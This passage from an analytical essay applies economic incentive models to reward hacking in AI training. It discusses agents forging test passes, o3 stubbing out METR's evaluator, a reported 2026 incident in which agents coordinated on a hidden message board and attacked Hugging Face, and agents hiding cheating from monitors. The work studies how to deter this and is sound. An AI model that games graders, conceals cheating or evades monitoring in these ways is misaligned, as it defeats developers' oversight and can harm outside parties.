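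The last row of the table shows why the promise is hard to keep. Once the owners have responded to a β of 0.59, their data are clean enough to justify a β of 0.74, and switching to it lowers the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But owners who expect the switch will manipulate more from the start, which returns everybody to the fixed point, where the error is 0.32. Braverman and Garg's examiner, who promises to decide partly by lottery, has the same problem.

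A bank that deliberately underweights credit scores loses out to banks that use them fully, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point. They suggest that a government could improve accuracy by requiring banks to give the scores less weight. An AI developer who fixes the reward rule before a training run is committed to it for that run. But if test scores track quality well under a weak link to reward, the developer may see that as a good reason to strengthen the link before the next run.

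The best rule can also be steeper than the fixed point instead of flatter. Skill at preparing for exams may predict how well a student will study at university, in which case a college wants to detect that skill, γ, as well as η. In the numerical example, the best rule becomes steeper than the fixed point if γ gets more than 38% of the weight. A steeper rule may also be best if the designer values a higher x for its own sake, for example because studying for the exam is useful. Training an agent is similar, since the reward has to encourage work as well as measure it.

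### Executives who can misreport

In the model of executive pay in Goldman and Slezak (2006), *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, paying managers in company stock encourages them to work, but also to spend the firm's resources on making its results look better. The firm does best by tying pay less closely to performance than it would if managers couldn't misreport.

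Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2014), in *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, also find that pay should be less sensitive to reported earnings when managers can manipulate them. In their model, managers know their own productivity before the firm hires them, and the cost of manipulation is quadratic. The best contract is convex, meaning that each extra dollar of reported earnings adds more to pay when reported earnings are already high, so a single β can't describe it.

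Weaker pay incentives don't make managers' earnings reports honest. *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation* (Crocker and Slemrod, 2006) shows that no contract based on reported earnings can induce a manager both to maximise profit and to report it truthfully. A fixed payment would remove the incentive to lie, but also the contract's incentive to work, so the firm does better to tolerate some exaggeration. This result depends on the assumption that a very small exaggeration does the manager almost no harm.

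Sun, in *Executive Compensation and Earnings Management Under Moral Hazard*, a Federal Reserve Board paper from 2009, reaches the opposite conclusion about link strength. In Sun's model, a year is either good or bad, and hard work makes a good year more likely. After a bad year, the manager has a chance x of being able to report a good one, at a cost of c. Write G for the gap between what the manager gets for a good report and for a bad one, k for the cost of hard work, and p for the amount by which hard work raises the probability of a good year. The manager works hard if

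p × [(1 − x)G + xc] ≥ k

When the manager cannot misreport, a good year is worth G more to them than a bad one. When they can, they can report a bad year as a good one, so a good year saves them only the cost of lying. The ability to lie therefore insures the manager against failure, which weakens the incentive to work.

For example, let k and c both be 1, and let hard work raise the probability of a good year by 50 percentage points. Honest reporting requires a G of at most 1, but hard work requires at least 2, so no contract achieves both. To induce hard work, the firm needs a stronger link between outcomes and reward when the manager is more likely to have a chance to lie. G must be at least 2 if the manager never has that chance, 3 if the probability is 50%, and 11 if it is 90%.

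The disagreement comes from several assumptions. The most important may be that Sun's firm always wants hard work, at least in the main model, so it has to make up for any loss of motivation. Goldman and Slezak's firm can settle for less effort when motivating it becomes expensive. Sun's model gives a similar answer in the extreme case where the manager can always lie. No G is then large enough to motivate hard work, and the firm pays a flat salary.

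Another difference is that Sun's managers either lie or don't. Once G exceeds c, they lie at every opportunity, so raising G further doesn't make them lie more. In the model of Beyer and colleagues, where the cost is quadratic, a stronger incentive leads to more exaggeration.

Sun's managers also see the true result before deciding whether to lie. They lie only after bad years, so a higher cost of lying gives them another reason to work hard and avoid bad years. The firm can then weaken the pay incentive. Goldman and Slezak's managers choose how much to manipulate before they know the result, so this effect is absent. In that model, tougher penalties let the firm strengthen the pay incentive, which can increase manipulation.

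The models also differ in what the firm and its investors know about manipulation. Goldman and Slezak's investors correctly anticipate the exaggeration and allow for it, whereas investors in Sun's model can't tell whether a particular report is false. Beyer and colleagues assume that managers have no private information about how costly manipulation is. Schroth (2018), in *Managerial Compensation and Stock Price Manipulation*, studies managers who differ in how prone they are to manipulate, and finds that the more manipulative ones receive stronger incentives. These managers work harder and manipulate more, but may not earn the firm higher profits.

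The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Sun cites studies in which earnings manipulation and performance-based pay both rose from the late 1980s and both fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American accounting rules. That fits Sun's model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that performance pay causes manipulation. The series of accounting scandals that preceded the law may also have changed companies' behaviour. Crocker and Slemrod describe the evidence linking executive pay to outright fraud as mixed.

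A coding agent with a pass-or-fail reward resembles Sun's manager more than Beyer's. It may discover that its repair has failed and then have a chance to overwrite the test result, and a forged pass earns the same reward as a real one. In the example, flattening the reward would stop the agent from lying only when G fell to 1, but the agent would stop working hard as soon as G fell below the required level. Between those two values, it would neither work hard nor report honestly.

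### An application to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's argument to AI. Their central claim is that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. They start from five axioms:

- Quality has more than one dimension, such as accuracy, clarity and safety.
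- The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to allocate.
- Combining tools creates new dimensions of quality, because an agent can use each tool correctly and still combine them badly.

The agent behaves as if it weighted each dimension. A dimension that the evaluation covers gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the reward, w is the designer's own weight for it, and λ is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. A dimension outside the evaluation gets only (1 − λ)w, so the agent shifts effort towards the covered dimensions.

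One example has ten equally valuable dimensions, five of them covered, with λ = 0.5 and w = r = 1. If quality in each dimension grows with the square root of effort, the five uncovered dimensions receive 20% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. Cutting r to 0.1 raises their share to 45%, and the share approaches 50% as r approaches zero. In this model, flattening almost eliminates the distortion and has no downside.

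This result seems too optimistic, and it follows from two features of the model. The agent always uses its entire effort budget, even when the reward is weak. It also shares the designer's goals to some degree, through the (1 − λ)w term, so it works toward them once the reward no longer directs its effort. In this way it resembles Holmström and Milgrom's builder, who works without a bonus.

Wang and Huang's proof also needs an assumption beyond the axioms, that the reward ignores some dimensions completely. Without it, the evaluation could produce a single number that adds up all ten dimensions with exactly the designer's weights. That would satisfy the second axiom, because it compresses ten dimensions into one, but it would cause no distortion, because maximising the number is what the designer wants. The assumption reasonably describes many evaluations, but it doesn't follow from their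 being finite.

Wang and Huang then argue that tools make the problem worse. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Developers who can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. More generally, coverage falls towards zero if a constant share of pairs interacts and evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. If each tool interacted with only six others, 100 tools would create 400 dimensions, and the same budget would cover them all.

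Lower coverage doesn't necessarily mean more distortion, either, although Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows without bound. If the earlier example had 100 dimensions, with five still covered, coverage would fall from 50% to 5%, but the uncovered dimensions would receive 83% of the effort, much closer to their ideal share of 95%. The five covered dimensions would be too few to draw much effort away. If the reward for each then rose twentyfold, so that together they carried as much weight as all 100 dimensions should, the uncovered share would drop to 4%. Whether more tools lead to more hacking therefore depends on link strength as well as coverage.

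The proofs hold the evaluation fixed, so they concern specification gaming. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go further and make their work harder to evaluate, but they offer only a partial argument. They propose testing their theory by giving the same model more tools and measuring how quality changes in the aspects of its work that nobody evaluates.

### What a trained model has to lose

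Lowering β reduces manipulation in these models only because manipulation has a downside that doesn't shrink with β. For executives, Sun lists the cost of keeping auditors from reporting a discrepancy, damage to reputation and expected penalties. Crocker and Slemrod include the work of inventing and hiding false figures. Not all of these have a counterpart in a trained model.

Effort is a disadvantage to a model only if training makes it one, for example by deducting a fixed amount for every word the model writes. That deduction also applies to honest work, and overwriting a test result may take one line where repairing a fault takes hundreds. A limit on the number of steps also discourages tampering, because steps spent on it can't be used for the task. But the model then loses the reward those steps could have earned, and this loss shrinks along with β.

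Legal penalties have no direct equivalent in model training. The nearest is a deduction from reward when developers catch a model tampering. Flattening the reward makes this deduction a stronger deterrent only if developers keep the deduction fixed while lowering the reward for passing.

Reputation has a rough equivalent for AI models, because developers may retrain or withdraw a model they catch cheating. This deters only a planner that cares what happens after the current task, and a policy trained purely on scores for individual tasks may not.

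Developers often add a penalty to training for moving too far from the starting model, and this penalty is a closer match for the economists' cost. The penalty has weight τ, and tampering scores Δ higher than honest work on the measured outcome. At the optimum for the standard version of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of tampering, relative to honest work, by e^(βΔ/τ). If those odds start at 1 in 10,000 and βΔ/τ is 10, the trained model tampers about twice as often as it works honestly. Halving β lowers the odds to about 1 in 70. But a large enough Δ still overcomes the penalty, and halving β slows the learning of rare but useful behaviour in the same way.

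An AI model may also start with a disposition not to tamper, which could act like the cost of manipulation in economic models even if the AI feels no reluctance. In Anthropic's experiment, the model rewrote its reward only after training on milder forms of cheating. The economic models keep the cost fixed as the agent responds to incentives, but training appears to have lowered it in this experiment.

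## Random and hidden scoring criteria

Lowering β weakens the incentive to work as well as the incentive to manipulate. A designer who has several measures can instead keep the total reward the same and leave the agent unsure which measure will determine it. Exam boards do this when they keep the questions secret. Jeremy Bentham defended the practice for civil service exams in 1830, arguing that candidates who can't tell which part of the syllabus the examiners will choose have to learn all of it.

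Publishing the scoring criteria can encourage gaming. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools reacted to a magazine ranking with public weights. Some cut their full-time intake to raise their median test score, and others created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

Choosing the criterion at random differs from adding noise to a single measure. Added noise is the same whether the agent works or cheats, so it doesn't affect which the agent prefers. When a coin toss decides which of two measures counts, the agent's risk depends on its own choices. An agent that has put everything into one measure risks a lot, while an agent that has done equally well on both gets the same reward either way. In the earlier example of a random β, the toss set β to 0 or 2, and honest work was as risky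 as tampering. With two measures, the toss can set β to 0 for one and 2 for the other, so balanced work carries no risk from the toss.

### Balance as insurance

Ederer and colleagues model a worker with two tasks, one of which the worker finds cheaper. The employer wants both tasks done but doesn't know which one is cheaper for this worker. If x is effort on the cheaper task and y is effort on the more expensive one, the worker's cost is

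½(x + λy)²

where λ is greater than 1 and says how many times more expensive the second kind of effort is. Each unit of effort adds one unit to that task's measured outcome, and there is some measurement error.

If the employer pays the same rate for both tasks, the worker does only the easier one. An employer who knew which task was harder could pay λ times as much for it, which would make the worker willing to divide the effort evenly. An employer who doesn't know might let the worker choose between two contracts. Suppose that λ is 2, contract A pays 1 per unit for task 1 and 2 per unit for task 2, and contract B does the reverse. Contract A is meant for workers who find task 2 harder, but those workers prefer contract B, because it pays double for the task they find easier, and they then ignore task 2 altogether.

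Ederer and colleagues prove that when pay is a fixed sum plus a fixed rate for each task, no menu of public contracts gets both types of worker to do both tasks, however small the difference in cost.

Their alternative is a coin toss. The employer promises to pay b per unit for one task and nothing for the other, and the worker chooses how to divide the effort before the coin picks the task. (In the general version, the other task earns kb per unit, where k lies between −1 and 1.) A worker who does mostly the cheaper task will be badly off if the coin picks the other one, and that is when extra pay is worth most to a risk-averse worker. With the exponential utility described earlier, an extra unit of pay is then worth e^(rb(x − y)) times as much as it would be if the coin picked the cheaper task. The worker therefore shifts effort towards the expensive task until this ratio equals the ratio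 of the costs, λ. The remaining gap is

x − y = ln λ / (rb)

A more risk-averse worker leaves a smaller gap, because spreading effort reduces risk. The table below gives an example in which λ is 2 and the coin flip determines which task earns 3 per unit.

| Risk aversion (r) | Effort on cheaper task | Effort on expensive task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
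| 4 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

*Calculated from the model of Ederer and colleagues, with k = 0.*

The risk-neutral worker in the top row cares only about the average rate, which is 1.5 for each task, and so behaves as if the employer paid 1.5 for both with certainty. A slightly risk-averse worker does less of the easier task but still none of the harder one. In this example, the worker does any of the harder task only if r exceeds about 0.23.

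Balance improves mostly because the worker does less of the easier task. Total effort falls from 1.5 units to about 0.7. An employer can restore the lost effort by raising b, but that increases the wage bill and makes the gamble larger.

### When a public rule does better

The worker dislikes the gamble, so the employer has to pay more to make the job acceptable. According to Ederer and colleagues, a public contract is better for the employer in any of these cases:

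- The employer knows which task the worker finds cheaper.
- The worker finds both tasks equally costly, unless the measurement errors on the two tasks are perfectly correlated.
- The worker isn't risk-averse enough for the toss to make them do both tasks.
- The employer's preference for balance is too weak to justify the extra cost of the expensive task.

In each case, some public contract induces the same overall effort with less risk.

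If the employer values balance enough, the coin toss beats every menu of public linear contracts when the worker only slightly prefers one task. Even a slight preference makes at least one type of worker abandon a task under a public menu, but it causes only a slight imbalance under the toss. The same is true when the worker is very risk-averse and measurement errors are small.

The toss also does better when measurement errors are negligible or almost perfectly correlated across the two tasks. Paying for both tasks normally lets some of the errors cancel out, and putting most of the weight on one task gives up that benefit. When the benefit is small, the employer can set k close to −1, so that output on the unpicked task reduces pay. The worker then faces enough risk to divide effort almost equally. In the limit, in all three situations, the employer does as well as one who knew which task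 the worker found easier.

These comparisons cover only linear contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that some public contract would do better than the toss if the employer could use any pay rule. They set such contracts aside as complicated to describe and hard for workers to understand. An AI developer has less need to keep the rule simple. Rewarding the lower of two scores, for example, gives even a risk-neutral agent a reason to keep them equal.

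The insurance motive also depends on graded outcomes. Ederer and colleagues point out that it would disappear in a 2001 model by MacDonald and Marx, in which each task either succeeds or fails. Effort then changes the probability of a payment but not its size, so a worker who has neglected a task gains no more from an extra unit of effort on it than any other worker would. A coding agent rewarded for passing a test also either succeeds or fails, and it may not be risk-averse.

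Even where the motive exists, it favours balance and not honesty. An agent that can falsify both measures can insure itself by falsifying both.

### Deterring a risk-neutral agent

Random criteria can deter an agent that is indifferent to risk, even with pass-or-fail rewards, if the agent has to manipulate each criterion separately. Suppose the agent meets neither of two criteria, a pass adds 1 to its utility, and faking either criterion subtracts 0.6. An agent that knows which criterion counts will fake it and gain 0.4. If a fair coin toss decides the criterion after the agent acts, faking one brings a pass only half the time, for an expected loss of 0.1. Faking both guarantees a pass but loses 0.2, so the agent does better not to cheat.

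| What the agent does | Cost | Net gain, criterion known | Net gain, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes one criterion at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Fakes both at 0.6 each | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fakes one criterion at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Fakes both at 0.4 each | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Makes one change at 0.6 that satisfies both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

*Illustrative figures. A pass is worth 1.*

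When faking costs 0.4, the toss no longer deters it. Faking either criterion is worthwhile, and faking both is better still.

The toss is also useless if one manipulation satisfies both criteria, as in the last row. For example, o3 replaced METR's evaluator with a stub that reported success for every program, so its program would have passed whichever test METR drew. Choosing tests at random protects against an agent that special-cases one test's inputs, but not against one that can rewrite the program that runs all the tests.

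The coin toss works by halving β for each criterion. An honest agent that meets both criteria still gets the full reward, because it passes whichever one the coin picks, whereas ordinary flattening would halve that reward too. With n equally likely criteria, each has a β of 1/n, and faking one is worthwhile only if the burden on the agent is less than 1/n of the value of a pass.

A designer could instead require the agent to meet both criteria every time. This deters an agent that meets neither criterion just as well as the toss does, since the agent would give up 1.2 (0.6 for each fake) to gain a pass worth 1. But the toss needs only half as many checks, and it better deters an agent that honestly meets one criterion. If both are required, that agent can give up 0.6 to fake the other and turn a certain fail into a certain pass, a gain of 1. With the toss, it already passes half the time,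 so faking the other criterion would gain it only 0.5. The drawback of the toss is that work meeting only one criterion passes half the time.

All this assumes that the agent gets only one attempt. If it can submit the same fake twice, with a fresh toss each time, it passes at least once with probability 0.75, and cheating at a cost of 0.6 becomes worthwhile again. Keeping the same criterion for the second attempt doesn't solve the problem, because the agent learns from a failure which criterion counts. It can fake one criterion and, if that fails, fake the other, which always succeeds and costs 0.9 on average. Braverman and Garg note a related difficulty with college admissions, where a candidate's overall chance depends on how many colleges run lotteries, so the colleges would have to coordinate.

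### Why manipulation can't be too cheap

Classification poses the same problem on a larger scale. A bank that approves loans with a statistical rule has to expect applicants to adjust their details to suit it. Geary and Gouk study what happens if the bank publishes two rules and picks one at random for each applicant, after the applicant has made any adjustments. They identify three ways in which this reduces manipulation compared with using either rule alone. In terms of an acceptance worth 1, they are:

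- *Deterrence.* Both rules reject the applicant, who could fool either of them at a cost between 0.5 and 1. That would be worthwhile for a certain acceptance but isn't for half a chance, so the applicant leaves their details alone. The agent that faces a cost of 0.6 in the table is an example.
- *Dilution.* The applicant can fool one rule for less than 0.5, but fooling the other as well would cost more than the extra half chance is worth. The applicant fools one rule and gets accepted half the time instead of always.
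- *Settling.* One rule already accepts the applicant and the other doesn't. Fooling the other would cost more than 0.5, so the applicant settles for half a chance.

All three can also affect deserving applicants, because the rules make mistakes and a creditworthy person may need to adjust their details to get a loan. The lottery therefore improves accuracy only if the people it discourages are mostly undeserving. Geary and Gouk show that a good pair of rules should be both accurate when nobody manipulates and hard to fool. Two rules that rely on the same piece of information wouldn't help, because one false entry could satisfy both.

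In Geary and Gouk's simplest illustration, the undeserving applicants form a cluster in the middle of a line, with equal groups of deserving applicants to the left and right. Each rule accepts everyone on one side of a cut-off. A rule's strategic risk is its error rate after applicants have responded to it. The best single cut-off has a strategic risk of 0.61, because every undeserving applicant crosses it and it rejects most of the deserving applicants on the far side. A lottery between a rule that accepts the left and a rule that accepts the right reduces the risk to 0.5 through dilution, since the undeserving applicants can't be on both sides at once and so get in only half the time.

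A bank could also get a risk of 0.5 by rejecting everybody, since half the applicants are undeserving. The example explains how the lottery works but does little to show its value. Another example is more encouraging. The deserving applicants form a ball, the undeserving ones form a ring around it, and a lottery between two curved boundaries reduces the risk from 0.43 to 0.34, mainly through deterrence.

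Geary and Gouk then tried lotteries between pairs of decision trees, which classify applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, on data about card fraud, consumer credit and houses. The lottery's accuracy advantage over the best single tree varied with how hard manipulation was, and peaked at 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively. These peaks come from a single split of the data into training and validation sets, but the researchers tried only 2,000 random pairs on each dataset, so better pairs may exist.

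The advantage appeared only when the cost of manipulation was intermediate, as the worked example suggests. If fooling a rule costs more than acceptance is worth, nobody tries to fool even one known rule, so the lottery has nothing to prevent. If fooling each rule costs less than half of what acceptance is worth, applicants who can fool both rules do so. As the cost of manipulation fell in the experiments, both approaches eventually became no more accurate than random guessing.

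Using more criteria might help when manipulation is easy, since satisfying one of n separate criteria gives only a 1/n chance of passing. Geary and Gouk found little benefit from using more than two, and on two of the datasets a larger number sometimes reduced accuracy. But they ran this test at the level of manipulation difficulty where pairs had shown their largest advantage, so the result is weak evidence about easier manipulation. Finding criteria that are all accurate and must each be manipulated separately also gets harder as the number grows.

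### A published lottery and a secret rule

A designer can keep an agent uncertain about how it will be scored by announcing that the criterion will be drawn at random, or by fixing a criterion and keeping it secret. The two methods may look the same to an agent making a single isolated decision. If ten criteria seem equally likely, faking any one of them gives the agent a 0.1 probability of passing, whether the designer is about to draw the criterion or chose it a year ago.

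A secret, fixed criterion and a published lottery differ when the agent can learn. Suppose faking a criterion reduces an agent's net gain by 0.6. An agent that discovers the secret criterion can raise its net gain from 0 to 0.4, so the information is worth 0.4 to one agent and 40 in total to a hundred agents that share it. The group would still be far ahead if one agent gave up a pass to obtain the information. If the designer instead publishes the lottery and makes a new draw each time, the agents have nothing more to learn about the criteria, and faking one still isn't worthwhile.

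Geary and Gouk simulated this kind of learning. Agents were classified one after another and shared their results, with 5% of the reports wrong, to work out which rule was in use. At first, a secret fixed tree did at least as well as the published lottery, and much better on two of the three datasets. On the fraud data, that advantage was gone within 100 reports. By then the agents had largely identified the tree, and its accuracy had dropped to what it would have been without secrecy, which was below the lottery's. Agents who had learned which two trees were in a lottery still couldn't learn which one they would get.

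A hundred reports is very few compared with reinforcement learning, where a policy may receive rewards for many thousands of attempts. Every reward adjusts the same network, so training pools the observations automatically. A secret criterion that stays the same throughout training is therefore likely to shape the policy's behaviour even if nobody describes it to the model. Secrecy should last longer in a one-off evaluation if agents can't share what they learn and the criterion hasn't leaked. Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as a practical solution partly because they expect some information about any secret rule to leak over time.

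Lotteries have a different weakness. The designer, like Braverman and Garg's examiner, may abandon them once they have stopped the manipulation. Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable random draws as a remedy. The problem is milder in Ederer and colleagues' model. Before seeing the results, the employer expects equal output on both tasks and so has no reason to favour either pay rule. If the employer picks a rule after seeing the results, a worker who has concentrated on one task can expect the employer to choose the rule that pays less for it. This gives the worker a further reason to balance effort between the tasks.

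Even with a published lottery, an agent would also have some reason to study the scoring process, because it could gain from predicting the draw or from finding a flaw that makes the scorer accept anything.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents went to great lengths to find out how an evaluation scored them. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

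Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators also had each agent assigned a single main motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

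The agents' uncertainty about the scoring had mixed effects. They had found a way to produce the required data without completing the tasks. But they believed, from reading the paper that introduced the benchmark, that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the data. Their mistaken belief seems to have discouraged the simplest form of cheating, at least for a while, but it also gave them a strong reason to investigate the scorer and look for a way to deceive it.

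Their behaviour partly fits the earlier arithmetic about secrets. Agents with many different tasks faced the same scoring process, so a discovery about it could help all of them, and they looked for methods that would work on any task. Some risked their own success by running experiments to gather information for the others. A planner that cared only about its own reward would have little reason to do that, although some of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing. Others wrote that they wanted to help their peers.

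The evidence about motive is weaker than it looks from the percentages. AI agents did the classification, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to inspect it in detail. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. The two main categories also overlap, because an agent looking for records of other attempts may have wanted clues about the scoring. Many of the agents in the attack had no clear idea how it would help them and just hoped to find something useful. The transcripts were also incomplete, though they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

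It is even harder to say how much the hidden scoring contributed to the attack, because the investigation had no comparison group of agents that knew how the scoring worked. Impossible tasks also gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, some had enough computing budget to keep looking for days, and those that found the message board met hundreds of others already at work. Agents that knew how the scoring worked might not have attacked Hugging Face, but they would also have known that a forged answer would pass.

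## Occasional checks and penalties

The prospect of a check can discourage cheating even when nobody checks. In the July 2026 incident, the agents held back from the simplest forgery because they wrongly expected the scorer to audit their transcripts. When a developer does check, the measured outcome still sets the reward most of the time, but occasionally someone compares it with the true result and takes the reward back if the two don't match. This loosens the link between outcome and reward only for forged passes, whereas flattening would reduce the value of honest passes too. If checks catch tampering with probability d, a forged pass is worth only 1 − d of the full reward on average, while an honest pass keeps its full value.

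### Forfeits and fines

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) set out the standard economic analysis of deterrence. Becker treated a would-be offender as somebody who weighs the gain from a crime against the probability and the size of the punishment. Let a pass be worth 1, let tampering cost the agent c, and suppose that an agent caught tampering loses the pass and also pays a fine, F. A risk-neutral agent that would otherwise earn nothing tampers when

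(1 − d) − dF > c

Suppose that c is 0.1 and the developer catches 20% of tampering. Without a fine, tampering brings an expected reward of 0.8, far more than c. Forfeiting the reward would deter tampering on its own only if the developer caught more than 90% of it. At a 20% detection rate, adding a fine above 3.5 would deter tampering by bringing the expected reward below c. For example, a fine of 4 reduces it to 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

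If the score has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is enough to deter tampering. If checks catch a forged reward of Δ with probability d and the penalty is F, the agent's expected gain from forging is (1 − d)Δ − dF, which keeps rising as Δ grows.

A fine that grows with the forged reward avoids this problem. If the fine is φ times the forged reward Δ, and d is the probability of detection, the agent's expected gain from tampering is (1 − d − dφ)Δ, which is zero or less for every Δ once φ reaches (1 − d)/d. When the developer catches 20% of tampering, a fine of four times the forged reward deters tampering of any size. This assumes that the agent can't also interfere with the check, and that bigger forgeries are at least as easy to catch as small ones.

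### Rare checks and false alarms

Becker pointed out that a society could save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, because catching offenders is expensive and collecting fines costs very little. In the middle column of the table, heavier penalties can likewise make up for less frequent checks for tampering.

| Share of tampering caught | Fine needed, no false alarms | Fine needed, 5% false alarms |
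|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 8 | 16 |
| 5% | 17 | no fine is enough |
| 1% | 89 | no fine is enough |

*Illustrative figures. A pass is worth 1 and tampering costs 0.1.*

The last column assumes that the monitor also flags 5% of the attempts in which the agent didn't tamper. An agent that leaves the measurement alone now expects to pay fines too. If f is the rate of false alarms, the fine deters tampering only when

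F × (d − f) > 1 − d − c

If the monitor flags tampering no more often than it flags honest behaviour, d − f is zero or negative and no fine is large enough to deter tampering. When the two rates are equal, the fine is additive noise, which doesn't affect a risk-neutral agent's choice.

How a developer reduces the cost of checks therefore matters. An audit that examines one task in ten and never makes a mistake has d = 0.1 and f = 0, so a fine just over 8 is enough. A cheap monitor that looks at every task but judges badly might also catch 10% of tampering, while wrongly accusing 5% of honest agents. The fine then has to exceed 16, and an honest pass is worth only about 0.15 on average, because one honest agent in twenty loses its pass and pays the fine.

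People seem to give the certainty of punishment more weight, relative to its severity, than the formula does. Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Making long prison sentences even longer appears to add little deterrence. In Becker's theory, a stronger response to certainty implies that offenders like risk. There are more ordinary explanations, such as that offenders often don't know the penalties, and that an extra year at the end of a long sentence is too far away to matter much.

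A fine during training arrives immediately, so delay isn't a problem, but a policy learns about the fine only from the attempts that incur it. If the developer catches 1% of tampering and the policy tampers fifty times, there is a 61% chance that it is never fined, in which case all fifty attempts strengthen the habit. Over enough attempts, the average reward approaches the formula's prediction, but the policy may tamper many times before then.

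A planner that already knows about the checks could respond to them immediately. There is some evidence that such expectations matter. According to *why do models task game*, beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability influence whether the language model DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task.

### When cheating can be concealed

So far d has been a fixed number, but some ways of cheating are harder to detect than others, and a penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer those. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses this with a model in which an agent faces a series of tasks, some of them impossible. On each task the agent chooses one of four actions, and w is the probability it assigns to the task being impossible. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, the expected payoffs are:

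- *Honest work:* (1 − w)(1 − k), where k is the cost of the effort. On an impossible task the agent gives up, at no cost and for no reward.
- *Overt cheating:* 1 − D − c, where D is the probability that the monitor detects it.
- *Concealed cheating:* 1 − d − c − s, where d is a lower probability of detection and s is the extra cost of concealment.
- *Reporting that the task can't be solved:* 0, unless the developer pays for reports.

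In Hochberg's main example, honest effort costs 0.05, cheating costs 0.01, and concealing the cheating costs a further 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating.

| Action | No penalty | Reward withheld if caught | No reward for any cheating | Withheld if caught, reports paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
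| Overt cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| True report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| False report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

*Calculated from Hochberg's example. In the last column, a report earns 1 and the developer checks 20% of reports.*

Without a penalty, overt cheating is the best choice on every task. Withholding the reward makes honest work the best choice on tasks that the agent knows it can solve, because honest work earns 0.95 on them and concealed cheating earns 0.87. On impossible tasks, honest work earns nothing and concealed cheating still earns 0.87, so the agent switches from overt to concealed cheating.

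Concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating when the penalty it avoids is greater than the cost of concealment:

D − d > s

When that is so, the penalty ends cheating on impossible tasks only if concealed cheating pays less than giving up:

d > 1 − c − s

In the example, the monitor would have to detect more than 97% of concealed cheating. The threshold is this high because the agent can't earn anything honestly, so any reward that outweighs the small downside of cheating is better than none.

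An agent that isn't sure whether it can solve a task may cheat on solvable tasks as well. It conceals its cheating when

w > 1 − (1 − d − c − s)/(1 − k)

which is about 0.08 in the example. A suspicion of 8% that the task is impossible is therefore enough. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart and 30% of tasks are impossible, concealed cheating is the best choice on all of them. In Hochberg's simulations of this case, the agent first became honest on almost every task, and concealed cheating took over later.

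A fine also falls mostly on overt cheating, so it widens the gap between overt and concealed cheating. A large enough fine ends concealed cheating on impossible tasks, but in the example it has to exceed 8.7 times the reward, or 17.4 times if the monitor flags 5% of honest behaviour. The developer can't work out these figures from the monitor's flags alone, because they depend on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

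The penalty may even appear to have worked. In the example, the share of episodes flagged by the monitor falls from 29% to 3%, while the agent still cheats on all of the impossible tasks, which are 30% of the total. Hochberg suggests comparing the flags with those of a second monitor that isn't used in training. If the second monitor caught 60% of concealed cheating, it would flag 18% of episodes, and the gap between 18% and 3% would reveal the problem. The comparison fails if both monitors miss the same cheating.

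### How far the model applies

Hochberg chose the numbers for illustration, and the model's relevance to training language models is untested. The model assumes that honest effort always succeeds on a solvable task, that undetected cheating always earns the full reward, and that the agent's costs count in training. It also assumes that the detection probabilities never change and that the agent has learned from experience how likely each kind of task is to be impossible. The basic version further assumes that the monitor never flags honest behaviour and that the agent learns separately for each level of belief.

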